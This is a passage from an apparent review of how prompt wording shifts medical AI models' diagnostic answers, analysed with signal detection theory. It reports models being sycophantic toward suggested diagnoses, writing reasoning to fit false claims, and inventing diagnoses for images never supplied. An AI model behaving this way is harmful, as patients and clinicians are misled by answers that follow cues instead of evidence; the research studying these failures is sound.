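The wording of a prompt can change a model's answers even without a request for caution or anything else. In *When Prompts Mislead*, Park and Park (2026) tested FundusExpert-1B, a small open-source model built for photographs of the back of the eye. Each image showed either a hemorrhage or drusen (yellow deposits under the retina), never both. They asked the model to decide whether the image was "positive for Hemorrhage or Drusen" and to answer with one of the two.

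They then added a sentence adapted from a medical reference text. One described hemorrhages as "deep red in color and broader in shape", with diffuse margins. The other described drusen as "yellow deposits on dilated eye exams". Neither sentence referred to the image in question. If we treat drusen as the positive label, the reported sensitivities give these results:

| Added sentence | Drusen images called drusen (of 50) | Hemorrhage images called drusen (of 50) | d′ | c |
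|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41 | 33 | 0.50 | −0.66 |
| Describes drusen | 45 | 39 | 0.51 | −1.03 |
| Describes hemorrhage | 36 | 32 | 0.22 | −0.47 |

Both textbook descriptions moved the model's answers toward the finding they described. With the description of drusen, the model correctly identified four more cases of drusen but also mislabelled six more hemorrhages as drusen, so its threshold shifted without any gain in discrimination. With the description of hemorrhage, it correctly identified only one more hemorrhage and missed five more cases of drusen. d′ also fell with this second description, but with 50 images of each kind, the fall may be due to chance.

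Park and Park call their results a case study. The numbers are small, and the experiment used a single one-billion-parameter model that was already close to guessing on hemorrhages. Every eye had one of the two findings and the model could not answer "neither", so the experiment shows a description changing which disease the model names. It does not test whether a description would also lead the model to report disease in healthy eyes, though I'd expect a similar shift.

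### When the prompt suggests a diagnosis

Unlike a description of drusen, a sentence like "my doctor thinks this is drusen" contains information about the patient, because doctors are right more often than chance. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to go along with what a user seems to believe. It is a different problem from the wording of the task, because some movement toward the user's suggestion is correct and the error is moving too far.

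Park and Park's second experiment comes close to this situation, although the prompt didn't attribute the suggestion to anyone. Commercial software first outlined the actual lesion, which raised the model's accuracy from 58% to 75%. The researchers then added "Findings are suggestive of" followed by one of the two diagnoses. Accuracy rose to 85% when the statement was right and fell to 46% when it was wrong.

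Although accuracy was below 50%, sorting the answers by what the statement said suggests that the text did not completely override the evidence in the image.

| Statement, with the lesion outlined | Drusen images called drusen (of 50) | Hemorrhage images called drusen (of 50) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47 | 22 | 1.71 | −0.70 |
| Suggests drusen | 49 | 37 | 1.41 | −1.35 |
| Suggests hemorrhage | 33 | 14 | 1.00 | +0.09 |

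Under either suggestion, the model still answered "drusen" for many more drusen images than hemorrhage images. It was still using the image, though less well than before, but the suggestion had moved its threshold by 1.4. In the first experiment, the thresholds under the two neutral descriptions differed by less than 0.6.

These figures also show when such a suggestion is worth including in the prompt. If a doctor's guess is right in a share r of cases, the model's accuracy with the guess in its prompt is 0.85r + 0.46(1 − r). This is higher than its 75% accuracy without the guess only when r is above about 74%. But when r is above about 75%, the doctor's guess alone is more accurate than the model with the guess. If the doctor's mistakes are unrelated to the model's, including the guess therefore gives the best result only when r is between about 74% and 75%.

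When the prompt contained a wrong statement, asking the model to describe the lesions step by step before answering reduced accuracy further, to 36%, and the model recognised only four of the 50 hemorrhages. Park and Park suggest that the model wrote a description to fit the false claim. They may be right, but they didn't test step-by-step description with a true statement or no statement, so it might have made this small model less accurate regardless of the statement.

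### Yes-or-no questions and negation

Chest X-ray models are often tested with questions about one named finding. In *HalluCXR*, Wang and Li (2026) asked six models "Is there evidence of" a particular finding in 856 X-rays and told them to begin their answer with YES or NO. The finding was present in 79% of cases. The sensitivities and specificities given below for Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.1 are calculated from their reported error rates and balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity).

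| Model | Wrong answers | Balanced accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 20.8% | 52.7% | about 98% | about 7% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 20.9% | 50.0% | about 100% | about 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 29.8% | 74.2% | about 67% | about 81% |
| Qwen2-VL | 65.0% | 54.8% | 20.8% | 88.8% |

When asked a yes-or-no question that named a disease, Gemini and LLaVA-NeXT answered yes nearly every time, but Qwen2-VL defaulted to no, so this kind of question doesn't push every model toward yes. Because most findings were present, Gemini and LLaVA-NeXT made fewer errors than GPT-5.1, the only one of the four models that could tell present findings from absent ones reasonably well. Wang and Li didn't vary the question, so their results can't show that its wording caused the models' leanings.

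Wang and Li also asked the models to describe all visible findings in the same images. Among the five models that write text, 82% to 97% of these open replies contained an error, compared with 21% to 65% of yes-or-no replies. Wang and Li recommend yes-or-no questions as an easy first defence, but the comparison overstates their benefit because an open reply has many more chances to go wrong. Gemini's error rate fell from 96% to 21%, but its yes-or-no answers carried almost no information about the image.

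The best evidence against a general tendency to answer yes comes from a test on legal texts. People answering surveys tend to agree with whatever a question asserts, which psychologists call acquiescence. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, tested five models for this habit by asking about contract clauses and other legal passages in several ways. The neutral form offered a choice, such as "Valid" or "Void". Another form asked "Is this clause valid?", and three more asked "Do you agree", "Don't you agree" or "Do you disagree" that it is valid. The English part of the test had 3,394 questions. The table shows the share of answers that affirmed the first option ("Valid" in the example). In the last column, for "Do you disagree", affirming that option means answering no.

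| Model | Choice of two | "Is this…?" | "Do you agree…?" | "Don't you agree…?" | "Do you disagree…?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 86% | 59% | 67% | 75% | 41% |
| Mistral-24B | 80% | 38% | 42% | 49% | 22% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 88% | 71% | 75% | 80% | 47% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 52% | 37% | 38% | 42% | 8% |
| GPT-4o | 63% | 37% | 42% | 47% | 43% |

Every model gave fewer positive answers when the choice was turned into a plain yes-or-no question, and answers equivalent to "no" rose by 31% to 203%. If the same held for medical questions, asking GPT-4o "Does this patient have diabetes?" would produce fewer positive labels than asking it to choose between "diabetes" and "no diabetes". In German and Polish, the wording also changed the answers, but not in a consistent direction.

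Braun concludes that the models prefer the word "no" whatever it means, because four of the five also answered "no" to the "disagree" question more often than they chose the second option in the neutral one. I find this hard to reconcile with the counts. In the "disagree" form, "no" corresponds to the first option, so the fair comparison is with first-option answers. A model biased toward the word "no" would affirm the clause more often when asked whether it disagrees than when asked "Is this clause valid?". Only GPT-4o did; the other four affirmed it less often, which looks more like a bias against endorsing the statement, however the question is worded. The neutral question also listed the first option first, so part of the drop may come from losing the advantage of that order.

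The models also showed something like acquiescence, saying yes more often when the yes-or-no question was more leading. All five said yes more often to "Do you agree" than to the plain question, and more often still to "Don't you agree", where GPT-4o's yes answers rose from 37% to 47%. The negated form is ambiguous in English, so that last increase is weaker evidence. All three forms still produced fewer positive answers than the neutral choice.

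### An assigned role

Mental health applications often prompt the model to act as a therapist. Sankar, Nafar and colleagues (2026), who work at the online therapy company BetterHelp, compared that role with a control in *Analyzing LLM Reasoning to Uncover Mental Health Stigma*. In one condition they told the model "You are an expert therapist solving a multiple-choice question", and in the other they told it to answer as "a generic respondent" and not to play a therapist.

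Eight models read short descriptions of people, most of whom had signs of a mental disorder. One description was of a man with ordinary troubles, who is sometimes worried or a little sad and sometimes sleeps badly, but otherwise gets along well with his family and others. The models wrote out their reasoning before choosing an answer, and another model marked passages in the reasoning that showed stigma, including any that treated normal behaviour as a symptom.

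When reasoning about the man with ordinary troubles, the models' most common fault was treating normal behaviour as a symptom. They did this with or without the therapist role, but more often with it. Some over-interpretations, such as reading religious practice as a possible psychiatric sign, appeared only with the role. Yet in their final answers, models playing a therapist were usually more willing to have the person as a neighbour or friend, which the study counts as the less stigmatising choice.

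So the role affected what the models wrote about illness, but this does not show that it raises the positive rate. The questionnaire included an item that would have tested this, asking how likely the person was to have a mental illness, but Sankar and colleagues analysed only the reasoning for that question and left out the answers. Their count of faults also covers more than over-diagnosis. For example, they marked a model down for saying that a person showed signs of an eating disorder, even though they had written the description to portray one. The ordinary-troubles case does not have this problem.

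Differences between models also need some caution. Claude Opus 4.5 had 18 marked passages for the ordinary-troubles case, against 40 to 58 for other models, but it also did the marking. Clinicians who checked 100 of its judgments mostly agreed with them, so a large bias in its own favour is less likely but still possible.

### A stated base rate

Sometimes the prompt includes the condition's base rate (how common it is), which a model should use. In a simple case, the correct adjustment is easy to calculate in log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), because a change in the base rate adds the same amount for every case. The log-odds are −1.39 at a base rate of 20% and +1.39 at 80%. An ideal judge who learns that the base rate is 80% rather than 20% should therefore raise the log-odds of a positive answer by 2.77 in every case, which multiplies the odds by 16.

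Laubrock gave models German texts and asked whether a human or an AI had written each one, after telling the models in the prompt that about 20%, 50% or 80% of the texts in the study came from an AI. The test used six base models, which have only learned to continue text, and their post-trained versions, which had been trained further to act as assistants.

Raising the stated share from 20% to 80% moved c toward "AI" by 1.19 on average over 72 comparisons. It moved d′ by 0.14, in no consistent direction. In 24 of the comparisons c didn't move, because the model gave nearly every text the same answer at both shares. In the 14 comparisons where the answers varied enough for a clean test, c shifted reliably in all 14 and d′ shifted reliably in three.

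The models seldom shifted by the right amount. The base models moved their log-odds by 0.18 to 1.40, multiplying the odds by between 1.2 and 4 when they should have multiplied them by 16. After post-training, five of the six models moved too far, by 3.67 to 10.93, which multiplies the odds by between about 39 and 56,000. The exception, OLMo 3 Think, still moved too little. Word order also mattered. The post-trained Gemma 3 4B moved by 5.61 instead of 10.65 when Laubrock named the share of human texts before the share of AI texts, although both versions of the sentence give the same information.

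Some of this excess may arise only because post-trained models gave more extreme log-odds overall, which also widened the differences between texts. Relative to that spread, post-trained models in most families still gave the base rate more weight than the base models did, but the contrast was much smaller.

A post-trained model could treat a passing mention of prevalence, such as "This clinic sees many patients with lupus," as nearly decisive in a diagnosis, even if it was meant as background. This is an extrapolation from judgments about authorship, in which the models were close to guessing and had little else to go on. The base rate might have less influence when the medical record is clear.

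### Sample answers, option order and temperature

Prompts often show the model what a reply should look like. In *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams*, Lasik, Pokrywka and colleagues (2026) examined an older test with answer options A to E, whose instructions included a sample answer to show the format. Compared with the distribution of correct answers, the models' answers leaned toward the letter in the sample, and the order in which the instructions listed the letters seemed to matter too. The researchers removed the sample and the list and restricted the models' output to permitted answers.

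A diagnostic prompt that illustrates its format with "Diagnosis: yes" could have the same effect. By contrast, solved cases removed a model's lean toward heart disease in Maliha and Kabir's study, perhaps because they showed both answers.

The order of the options can matter a lot, even without a sample. In Laubrock's authorship test, changing "human or AI" to "AI or human" moved the threshold, c, by 0.78 on average. The base version of OLMo 2 labeled 89% of short chat messages as AI with one order and none with the other.

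Some sensitivity to wording comes from prompts that leave the task unclear. Pecher, Spiegel and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification*, compared bare prompts with prompts that stated the task and the permitted labels, using ten wordings of each kind on general text tasks. On multiple-choice questions, accuracy varied by 20 to 30 percentage points across the bare wordings and by only 2 to 3 points across the fuller ones. On other tasks the fuller prompts sometimes did worse, particularly with base models. After a bare prompt, the label words can have such low probabilities that which one ranks higher is nearly random. Low label probabilities can't explain the lean toward HIGH in Liu and colleagues' diabetes test, because the two labels together had at least 98% of the probability.

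People sometimes treat temperature, a setting outside the prompt, as a way to make a model bolder or more cautious. It controls how randomly the model chooses each token. When the reply is a single word, a temperature of T raises the odds between two labels to the power 1/T. If a model gives "yes" 80% and "no" 20% at T = 1, the odds are 4 to 1. At T = 2 they become 2 to 1, so the model says yes 67% of the time, and at T = 0.5 they become 16 to 1, or 94%. A case that starts at 20% "yes" moves to 33% at T = 2 and 6% at T = 0.5. Raising the temperature therefore moves the probabilities closer to 50%, but no temperature changes which label is more probable.

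Longer replies are less predictable, because a different choice early on can lead to a different answer. In Cacioli's test of three small models answering trivia questions, temperature did not act as a pure threshold shift. Raising it from 0.1 to 2.0 moved c but also raised the area under the curve by 0.07 to 0.15. Cacioli's c describes how the model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, so these figures don't carry over to disease labels. In Zhang and Beheshti's test, where models wrote an analysis before the verdict, raising the temperature from 0 to 0.7 under the neutral prompt left MedGemma 27B's flag rate almost unchanged but raised Llama 3.1-70B's from 70% to 84%. Changing to the conservative prompt lowered those rates by 61 and 51 points, respectively.

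### Three explanations for the shift

A phrase in the prompt could move a model toward a positive diagnosis in at least three ways. The model might treat the phrase as evidence that the disease is likely. It might respond as though missing the disease had become more harmful. Or the phrase might make the label's words more probable, whatever the patient's record contains.

The first two are hard to tell apart from yes-or-no answers, and a little algebra shows why. Let L be the number of times more likely a patient's record would be if the patient were ill than if the patient were healthy, and let p be the base rate. In terms of odds, the rule from medical decision theory that Liu and colleagues cite is to answer yes when

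L × p/(1 − p) > harm / benefit

Doubling the odds p/(1 − p) halves the likelihood ratio L that the record must reach, and so does halving the ratio of harm to benefit. Both changes lower the criterion c and leave the sensitivity d′ the same. But new evidence should raise the probability of disease, while a change in the harm-to-benefit ratio should affect only the label. One could therefore ask for a probability with each label and check whether the probability changes.

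Laubrock's results show that models can treat wording as evidence about the base rate, since they moved in the right direction when the prompt stated one. The results don't show that models infer a base rate from subtler cues. That inference would be reasonable, because people usually describe drusen when they suspect drusen, and a person who talks to a therapist is more likely than average to have a mental disorder. The fundus descriptions fit this account, but they also contained the words "Hemorrhage" and "Drusen", which were the two permitted answers, so the third explanation fits them equally well. Describing the finding without naming it would be an easy way to test which explanation is right.

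There is less evidence that wording changes how models weigh false alarms against misses. Zhang and Beheshti's conservative prompt had the effect that would be expected if the models gave more weight to avoiding false alarms. But the prompt never mentioned the consequences of either error, and it told the models which answer to prefer in doubtful cases, so they may simply have followed that instruction. In Yu and colleagues' intensive-care test, one model's written reasons for a false positive included avoiding underdiagnosis, though a model's written reasons may not be what produced its answer.

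The evidence is clearest for the effect on the label's words, because some changes that moved the answers gave no information about the case or about how bad each kind of error would be. Examples include giving "C" as the sample answer before an exam question and changing the order of "human or AI" when asking who wrote a text. Pecher and colleagues also measured label preferences directly, by running the prompt with an empty text in place of a case. Correcting for those preferences improved accuracy almost as consistently as adding solved examples, so a good part of the error was present before the model read a case.

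The same phrase could work in more than one of these ways. The therapist role, for example, can't work only through label words, because it changed the reasoning and the final answers in opposite directions. In a diagnostic test, giving the model an empty patient record would show how much of the shift occurs without a case. Reversing the question would also help separate the explanations. If a phrase makes "yes" more probable as a word, it should also produce more yes answers to "Is this patient free of heart disease?", whereas a model that has taken the phrase as evidence of illness, or as a reason to avoid misses, should answer no.

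## Why wording matters more in unfamiliar domains

A phrase in the prompt should change far more diagnoses when the model can hardly tell what the patient's record shows than when the record points clearly to an answer. If so, wording does the most damage in unfamiliar domains, meaning diseases, populations, languages or kinds of data that were scarce in the model's training. This argument is mostly arithmetic, and there is little direct evidence for it.

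### Adding up the case and the prompt

Log-odds are convenient here because independent pieces of evidence add. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) describes a language model's belief in this form, as the log-odds before any evidence plus the log of the likelihood ratio. A similar sum works for a diagnosis:

log-odds of "yes" = contribution of the case + contribution of the prompt

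The model answers yes when the contributions from the prompt's wording and the patient's case add up to more than zero. Suppose a phrase in the prompt contributes +1. For a familiar disease, a typical ill patient's case might contribute +4 and a typical healthy patient's −4. The totals are then +5 and −3, which correspond to a 99% and a 5% probability of "yes", so both labels are right. For an unfamiliar disease, where the model distinguishes ill from healthy patients poorly, the cases might contribute only +0.5 and −0.5. The totals are then +1.5 and +0.5, and both patients get a positive label because the same +1 now outweighs the healthy patient's −0.5.

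Models seem to add evidence in roughly this way. Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, gave four open-weight models an image and a text passage that supported different answers, such as a photograph of a blue sky and a description of a gray one. They measured the log-odds with each source alone, then predicted the log-odds with both as a weighted sum of those two values plus the model's preference when it saw neither source. They fitted the weights on inputs with at most one degraded source and tested them on new inputs with both degraded. The sum explained 80% to 86% of the variation for three models and 69% for the fourth. Adding an interaction between the two sources barely improved the fit.

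When the researchers blurred the image, the answers moved toward the text. Mild blur reversed the preference of one model reading scanned documents. *When Modalities Conflict* (2025) similarly found that the less certain a model was about the text relative to the image, the less often it followed the text. However, these passages stated an answer outright, which the wording of a diagnostic question usually doesn't. Barua and colleagues also didn't manipulate the model's prior preference, which wording seems most likely to change.

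### How large the difference should be

Take equal numbers of ill and healthy people and a phrase that moves the threshold, c, from 0 to −0.5. The formulas for sensitivity and the false-positive rate then give these results for a model that discriminates very well (d′ = 3) and one that barely discriminates (d′ = 0.5):

| | d′ = 3, before | d′ = 3, after | d′ = 0.5, before | d′ = 0.5, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
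| Ill people labelled positive | 93% | 98% | 60% | 77% |
| Healthy people labelled positive | 7% | 16% | 40% | 60% |
| Positive rate | 50% | 57% | 50% | 69% |

The positive rate rises by about 7 points when d′ is 3 and about 19 points when d′ is 0.5. With a d′ of 3, the two bell curves barely overlap and few people fall between the old threshold and the new one. With a d′ of 0.5, both curves peak close to the threshold, so the same shift changes many more diagnoses to positive. A shift of this size can't raise the rate by much more than 19 points, even for a model that can't discriminate at all.

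This prediction of the signal detection model assumes that the phrase shifts c equally in both domains and leaves d′ unchanged. The first assumption is harder to defend. The second was nearly true for most of the models shown from Zhang and Beheshti's test, and *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) also reports a larger effect on response bias than on discriminability, for a different task.

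If the phrase adds the same amount to the log-odds in both domains, the gap should be much wider than 7 against 19. For an ideal judge, evidence x units of spread above the midpoint adds d′ × x to the log-odds, so a phrase that adds b moves c by −b/d′. If b is 1.5, c moves by −0.5 when d′ is 3, as in the table, but by −3 when d′ is 0.5. The positive rate in the unfamiliar domain would then rise from 50% to 99.8%.

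Answering yes for nearly every patient can be the right response. Learning that 82% of the patients are ill also adds 1.5 to the log-odds, and if the records contain almost no information about who is ill, this policy is then the most accurate. It is an error when the phrase gave no information about how many patients are ill.

Real models can also depart from the ideal judge in the opposite direction. A model that can't tell ill people from healthy ones may still produce large log-odds because it confidently misreads the records. If the cases contribute +4 or −4 but with the wrong sign almost half the time, d′ is close to zero, yet a push of +1 from the wording doesn't change any diagnosis. So wording should matter most where the case contributes little to the log-odds, which isn't quite the same as where the model is often wrong.

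In *Written Once, Read Differently*, Armstrong (2026) measured how one changed word affects a model's yes-or-no answer. He inserted "Yes" or "No" as the reply of 22 open-weight models to one question, such as whether chess is a sport, and then asked a different question about the same thing. The resulting shift in the log-odds of answering "Yes" to the second question varied in size and even in sign between pairs of questions. In one model, changing only the system prompt (the standing instructions placed before a conversation) reversed the internal mechanism that carried the effect. A phrase that adds 1 to the log-odds of diabetes might therefore add 3 to the log-odds of lupus, or lower them.

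The effect of wording also depends on the starting threshold, c. If c is already −1.5, a further shift of −0.5 adds fewer than 5 points to the positive rate at d′ = 0.5 but almost 10 at d′ = 3, so the shift has more effect where the model discriminates better, the reverse of the prediction. Some models start that low. Gemma 3-27B did under Zhang and Beheshti's neutral prompt, so a phrase encouraging it to flag more notes could hardly have had any effect.

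### Tests that vary both wording and familiarity

Nobody seems to have published the obvious experiment, which is to ask one model a diagnostic question in two wordings, for a common disease and a rare one, and compare how much the positive rate changes. Park and Park came close with their eye photographs, since outlining the lesion raised d′ from 0.5 to 1.7, but they added different sentences in the two conditions.

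The closest medical test, *6 Fingers, 1 Kidney* (Mayer, Kalinowski and colleagues, 2025), matched 100 medical images of rare anatomical variants, such as extra fingers or two kidneys fused into one, with 100 images of typical anatomy. 25 models answered simple questions about what was visible, with an average accuracy of 71% on typical images and 28% on atypical ones. GPT-5, a 2025 model since replaced, did best on atypical images, at 44%.

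The researchers then varied the prompt for some of the models. Telling a model to act as a medical expert didn't help on typical or atypical images. Mentioning that rare variants were possible raised accuracy on the atypical images by 4 to 14 percentage points in all but one model, where accuracy fell by 6 points. When the researchers reversed the language prior (the expectation a question's wording creates), the gap between typical and atypical images also reversed.

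The reversal fits the idea that wording can determine the answer when a model reads an image badly. The small gain from the hint fits it less well, because a model that got little from the image should have followed the hint more often. The hint probably helped little because the models already expected two separate kidneys. They reported two 96% of the time when shown a fused kidney, and a mild hint may be too weak to overturn such a strong expectation. Accuracy also counts only the answers that became right, so it doesn't measure how many answers the hint changed.

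In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, Bose (2026) found a much clearer contrast outside medicine by testing anchoring, the tendency of an estimate to drift toward a number mentioned beforehand. On general-knowledge quantities, the open-weight model gpt-oss-120B had a median anchoring index of 0.000, meaning the number typically had no effect on its estimates. On invented quantities, the index was between 0.90 and 1.01, meaning the model essentially repeated the number it had seen. People score about 0.49 on this index.

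Bose points out that this may not be a bias, since the anchor was the only information available about an invented quantity. The objection also holds for diagnosis, where the user's phrasing can be a real clue. But Bose tested only the two extremes, and diagnosis mostly falls between them, where the model has some relevant information but not enough.

In another of his experiments, wording mattered more on the familiar task. Scripted participants gave an obviously wrong answer about which line matched another in length, as in Solomon Asch's classic study of conformity. When the prompt named the study, gpt-oss-120B went along with them in 83% of trials on the classic task but only 39% on an unfamiliar version built from strings of symbols. Without the name, it never did so on either. The model often stated the right answer before overriding it, so weak evidence wasn't the cause. The prompt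 probably had more influence where the model recognised the script. A stock phrase from medical textbooks might likewise have more influence when the disease is well known.

The difference between languages is much smaller. *BanglaBBQ* (2026) measures how much models rely on stereotypes when a text doesn't contain the answer. Across three wordings, GPT-4.1-mini's bias score ranged from 0.264 to 0.475 in English and from 0.141 to 0.402 in Bangla, spreads of 0.21 and 0.26. The wider spread in Bangla fits the prediction, but three wordings are too few to establish a difference of 0.05. When the text did contain the answer, nearly all the models followed it almost every time, as expected under the additive account.

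Weak evidence can also make a model rely too much on other people's opinions. *Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity* (2025) gave nine models one sign and the verdicts of one to three colleagues, and stated how reliable each was. In a medical task, the models chose between appendicitis and diverticulitis using clues that were each right 66.7% of the time, and they gave all the evidence too little weight. In a legal task with 55% reliability, they gave colleagues' verdicts more than 1.55 times the proper weight. The study attributes the difference to uncertainty, but the tasks also differed in subject matter.

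Another, simpler explanation is that the models may have raised the log-odds by a similar small amount for a colleague's opinion in every task, and failed to reduce that amount when the colleagues were barely better than chance. One opinion with 55% reliability should add only 0.20 to the log-odds, so 1.55 times that is still 0.31, less than the 0.69 that a correctly weighted opinion would add in the medical task.

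### Stronger models on the same questions

Comparing weaker and stronger models on the same material is another way to vary how much information a model extracts from a case. In *How Prompts Move Language Model Behavior* (2025), the least accurate of three models (about 44%) had the highest framing-sensitivity score (about 0.57), and the most accurate (about 92%) had the lowest (about 0.24).

*FramingQA* (Kim, Bean and colleagues, 2026) found a similar trend in nine open models on questions from law, finance and medicine, including 100 diagnostic cases. Llama 3.1-8B answered 84% of multiple-choice questions correctly when the question named the right option and 34% when it named a wrong one. The 70B version answered 67% and 61% correctly.

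Better reading of the cases can't be the main reason for this result, even though it seems at first to support the account. On neutrally worded questions, all nine models scored between 55% and 62%, so the larger model was little more accurate than the smaller one. The named option seems to have had less influence on the larger model. The effects of misleading cues also didn't simply add up. Putting a misleading premise before a question that already named a wrong option left Llama 3.1-8B's accuracy at 39%, when a second cue should have lowered it. Kim and colleagues pooled the subjects, so these figures may not hold for diagnosis alone.

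### Unfamiliar records, languages and scales

Several medical studies attribute unstable answers to an unfamiliar domain, but none compares the effect of wording in unfamiliar and familiar domains. The most striking instability appears in *Aspect-Oriented Summarization for Psychiatric Short-Term Readmission Prediction*, in which Yoon, Ren and colleagues (2025) asked Llama-3.1-8B whether psychiatric patients would return to hospital within 30 days of discharge. At one hospital, 29% did. The reported scores imply that the model answered yes for roughly 24% of patients when it read the full discharge note and for roughly 80% when it read a short timeline made from the same note.

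In signal detection terms, c was about +0.6 and d′ only about 0.4 with the full note, while c was about −0.9 and d′ about 0.1 with the timeline. This is what one would expect if the details of each case had almost no effect on the model's answers. Yoon and colleagues suggest that the model had probably never seen similar data in training. However, the record changed rather than the wording of the question, and a timeline of major events may itself make a patient look more unwell.

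A study of orthopaedic notes gives a more extreme example of a model defaulting to one answer. *Reliability-Oriented Multilingual Orthopedic Diagnosis* (Ali, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested three open models on sorting notes in English, Hindi and Punjabi into diagnostic categories. On a test set with balanced categories, accuracy was between 19% and 31%. In Hindi and Punjabi, Zephyr-7B had an accuracy of 20%, an average precision of 4% and an average F1 (a score that combines precision and recall) of just under 0.07. A model would get these scores by giving every note the same label if five labels were equally common. The study lists six categories, so one may have been missing from this test.

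Ali and colleagues conclude that the meaning of the prompt effectively set the boundary between diagnoses. This is plausible for a model that gives every note the same label, but they didn't test it by varying the prompt. It's also unclear whether unfamiliarity with the language was responsible, because Zephyr did just as badly in English and the DeepSeek model did better in Hindi (31%) than in English (26%).

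In *Using Large Language Models to Measure Symptom Severity in Patients At Risk*, Chen, Horga and Escola (2025) had o3-mini, an OpenAI model from January 2025, score interviews on a 24-item psychiatric scale used for psychosis. The scale was unfamiliar to the model, which couldn't reliably list the items until they put the scale's manual in the prompt. In preliminary tests, seemingly harmless changes of wording could strongly affect the scores. They give no figures for this effect and no comparison with a better-known scale, so it is only anecdotal evidence that wording matters more in unfamiliar domains.

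Their results on language count against a broad version of this idea. With English instructions, the model scored interviews in Spanish, Korean and other languages about as accurately as English ones, so a model doesn't necessarily read a language poorly because it was less common in training. Braun's rewordings shifted answers in German and Polish, but in no consistent direction.

### When the image is missing

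The most extreme case is a model asked about an image it never received. *CMU Study Shows LLMs May Invent Information When Missing Key Data* (Sapio, 2026) describes an experiment in which Siddharth Vohra, a student at Carnegie Mellon University, asked Claude, GPT-5 and Gemini about a chest X-ray, brain MRI or skin image that he had deliberately left out. The questions came from 12 simulated patients who differed in age, sex and race. The models declined to answer in about 82% of roughly 11,700 responses because there was no image, and invented a diagnosis in the other 18%.

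The image contributed nothing to the answers, so the models' invented diagnoses depended on the rest of the prompt, including the patient's description. Claude diagnosed melanoma in nearly every response about a 65-year-old white man with a mole, and GPT-5 diagnosed sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease, for about 77% of young Black patients asking about a chest X-ray. Age and race are evidence about both diseases, but far too weak to justify a diagnosis.

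The experiment shows an extreme case of the mechanism. It is weaker evidence about unfamiliar diseases, where the model does receive data and may be overconfident in its interpretation. Vohra also varied the patient's description rather than the phrasing of the request.

### Rival explanations

A low d′ in an unfamiliar domain may just mean that the cases are hard for anyone. This is a serious problem for the readmission study. Classifiers that Yoon and colleagues trained on thousands of notes from the same hospitals reached an area under the curve of only 0.48 to 0.67, so the notes contain little information about who will return. The objection is weaker for the anatomy study, where three medical students' accuracy fell 8 points, from 91% on typical images to 83% on atypical ones, while the models' accuracy fell 43 points. The orthopaedic notes also contained enough information to classify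 most of them, since Ali and colleagues' specially trained model got 88% to 95% right.

The calculation gives the same result whatever the cause of a low d′. Wording should sway a model as much on a blurred X-ray of a common disease as on a sharp X-ray of a rare one, if d′ and the shift in c are the same. Familiarity would have a separate effect only if it changed how far the wording shifts c. An experiment could test this by matching familiar and unfamiliar cases on d′ and then varying the wording.

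The share of ill patients may also differ between domains, but this has little effect on the predicted rise in the positive rate. If 10% of people are ill instead of 50%, the predicted rises are 8.7 and 19.5 points instead of 7 and 19. The mix of cases does complicate Ali and colleagues' results. When they used the natural mix of diagnoses, the three models' accuracy rose to between 47% and 66%. But DeepSeek's average recall across categories also rose, from 0.26 to 0.69 in English, and that average shouldn't depend on how common each category is, so the two tests probably differed in some other way too.

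The third possibility is that the reference labels are noisy, since doctors disagree more about rare or poorly defined conditions. If a model has a true d′ of 3 but 10% of the reference diagnoses are wrong at random, its measured d′ falls to about 2.0. The positive rate doesn't depend on the reference labels, so the shift in c from 0 to −0.5 still raises it by 7 points, whereas a true d′ of 2 would give a rise of 12. The size of this rise can therefore help distinguish a model that reads cases poorly from one that only appears to because the labels are bad.

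### Why the answer may be "no" or "unsure"

Wording can shift answers towards "no" as much as towards "yes". A phrase that moves c from 0 to +0.5 lowers the positive rate by the same 7 or 19 points, so a cautious instruction should cause the most missed diagnoses where the model knows least.

Without such an instruction, the answer defaults to the model's learned prior. For a disease known to affect one person in 1,000, the log-odds start at about −6.9, so a phrase that adds 1 won't produce a positive label unless the record supplies almost all of the remaining evidence. Rarity can therefore protect against over-diagnosis, but it also makes the model worse at recognising the disease. The anatomy study found this kind of mistake in 41% to 95% of errors on atypical images, depending on the model, where the answer given was the one for normal anatomy. This protection is absent when the disease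 is common but the language or population is unfamiliar.

Thin records can also lead a model to answer "no", because a symptom that nobody mentioned looks like one the patient doesn't have. Chen and colleagues' model gave structured interviews about psychotic symptoms an average score of 36, close to the clinicians' average of 38 across the sample. It gave open-ended conversations an average of 28. The lowest possible score is 24, so the model found only about 4 of the 14 points above the minimum. The shortfall was larger in English (10 points) than in Spanish (5) or Korean (7), so the missing content seems to have mattered more than the language.

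A model can also decline to answer, but may not do so when it should. The models in Vohra's experiment usually declined when the image was absent. When Mayer and colleagues offered "Unsure" as an option, leading models chose it for only 2.5% of atypical images and 3.1% of typical ones, even though they got most of the atypical images wrong. An "unsure" option may therefore catch missing data but is unlikely to catch many cases that the model has misread.

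## How a model's confidence is obtained and scored

A confidence figure might flag the misread cases that an "unsure" option seldom catches. Researchers can take the figure from the probability of the label's tokens, ask the model to state it, or run the same prompt many times and count how many answers agree. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, point out that a model can have well-calibrated token probabilities and badly calibrated stated confidence, or the reverse. A claim that a model is overconfident is therefore incomplete without the method used to measure its confidence.

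### The probability of the label

A token probability is the probability that the model produces that token, which may not match the chance that the label is correct. If a label has several tokens, its probability is the product of theirs, so a four-token label with 0.9 for each token gets 0.9⁴, or 0.66. Researchers often use the geometric mean instead, which here is 0.9, to avoid penalising long labels. This choice could change whether "pneumonia" or "no evidence of pneumonia" scores higher.

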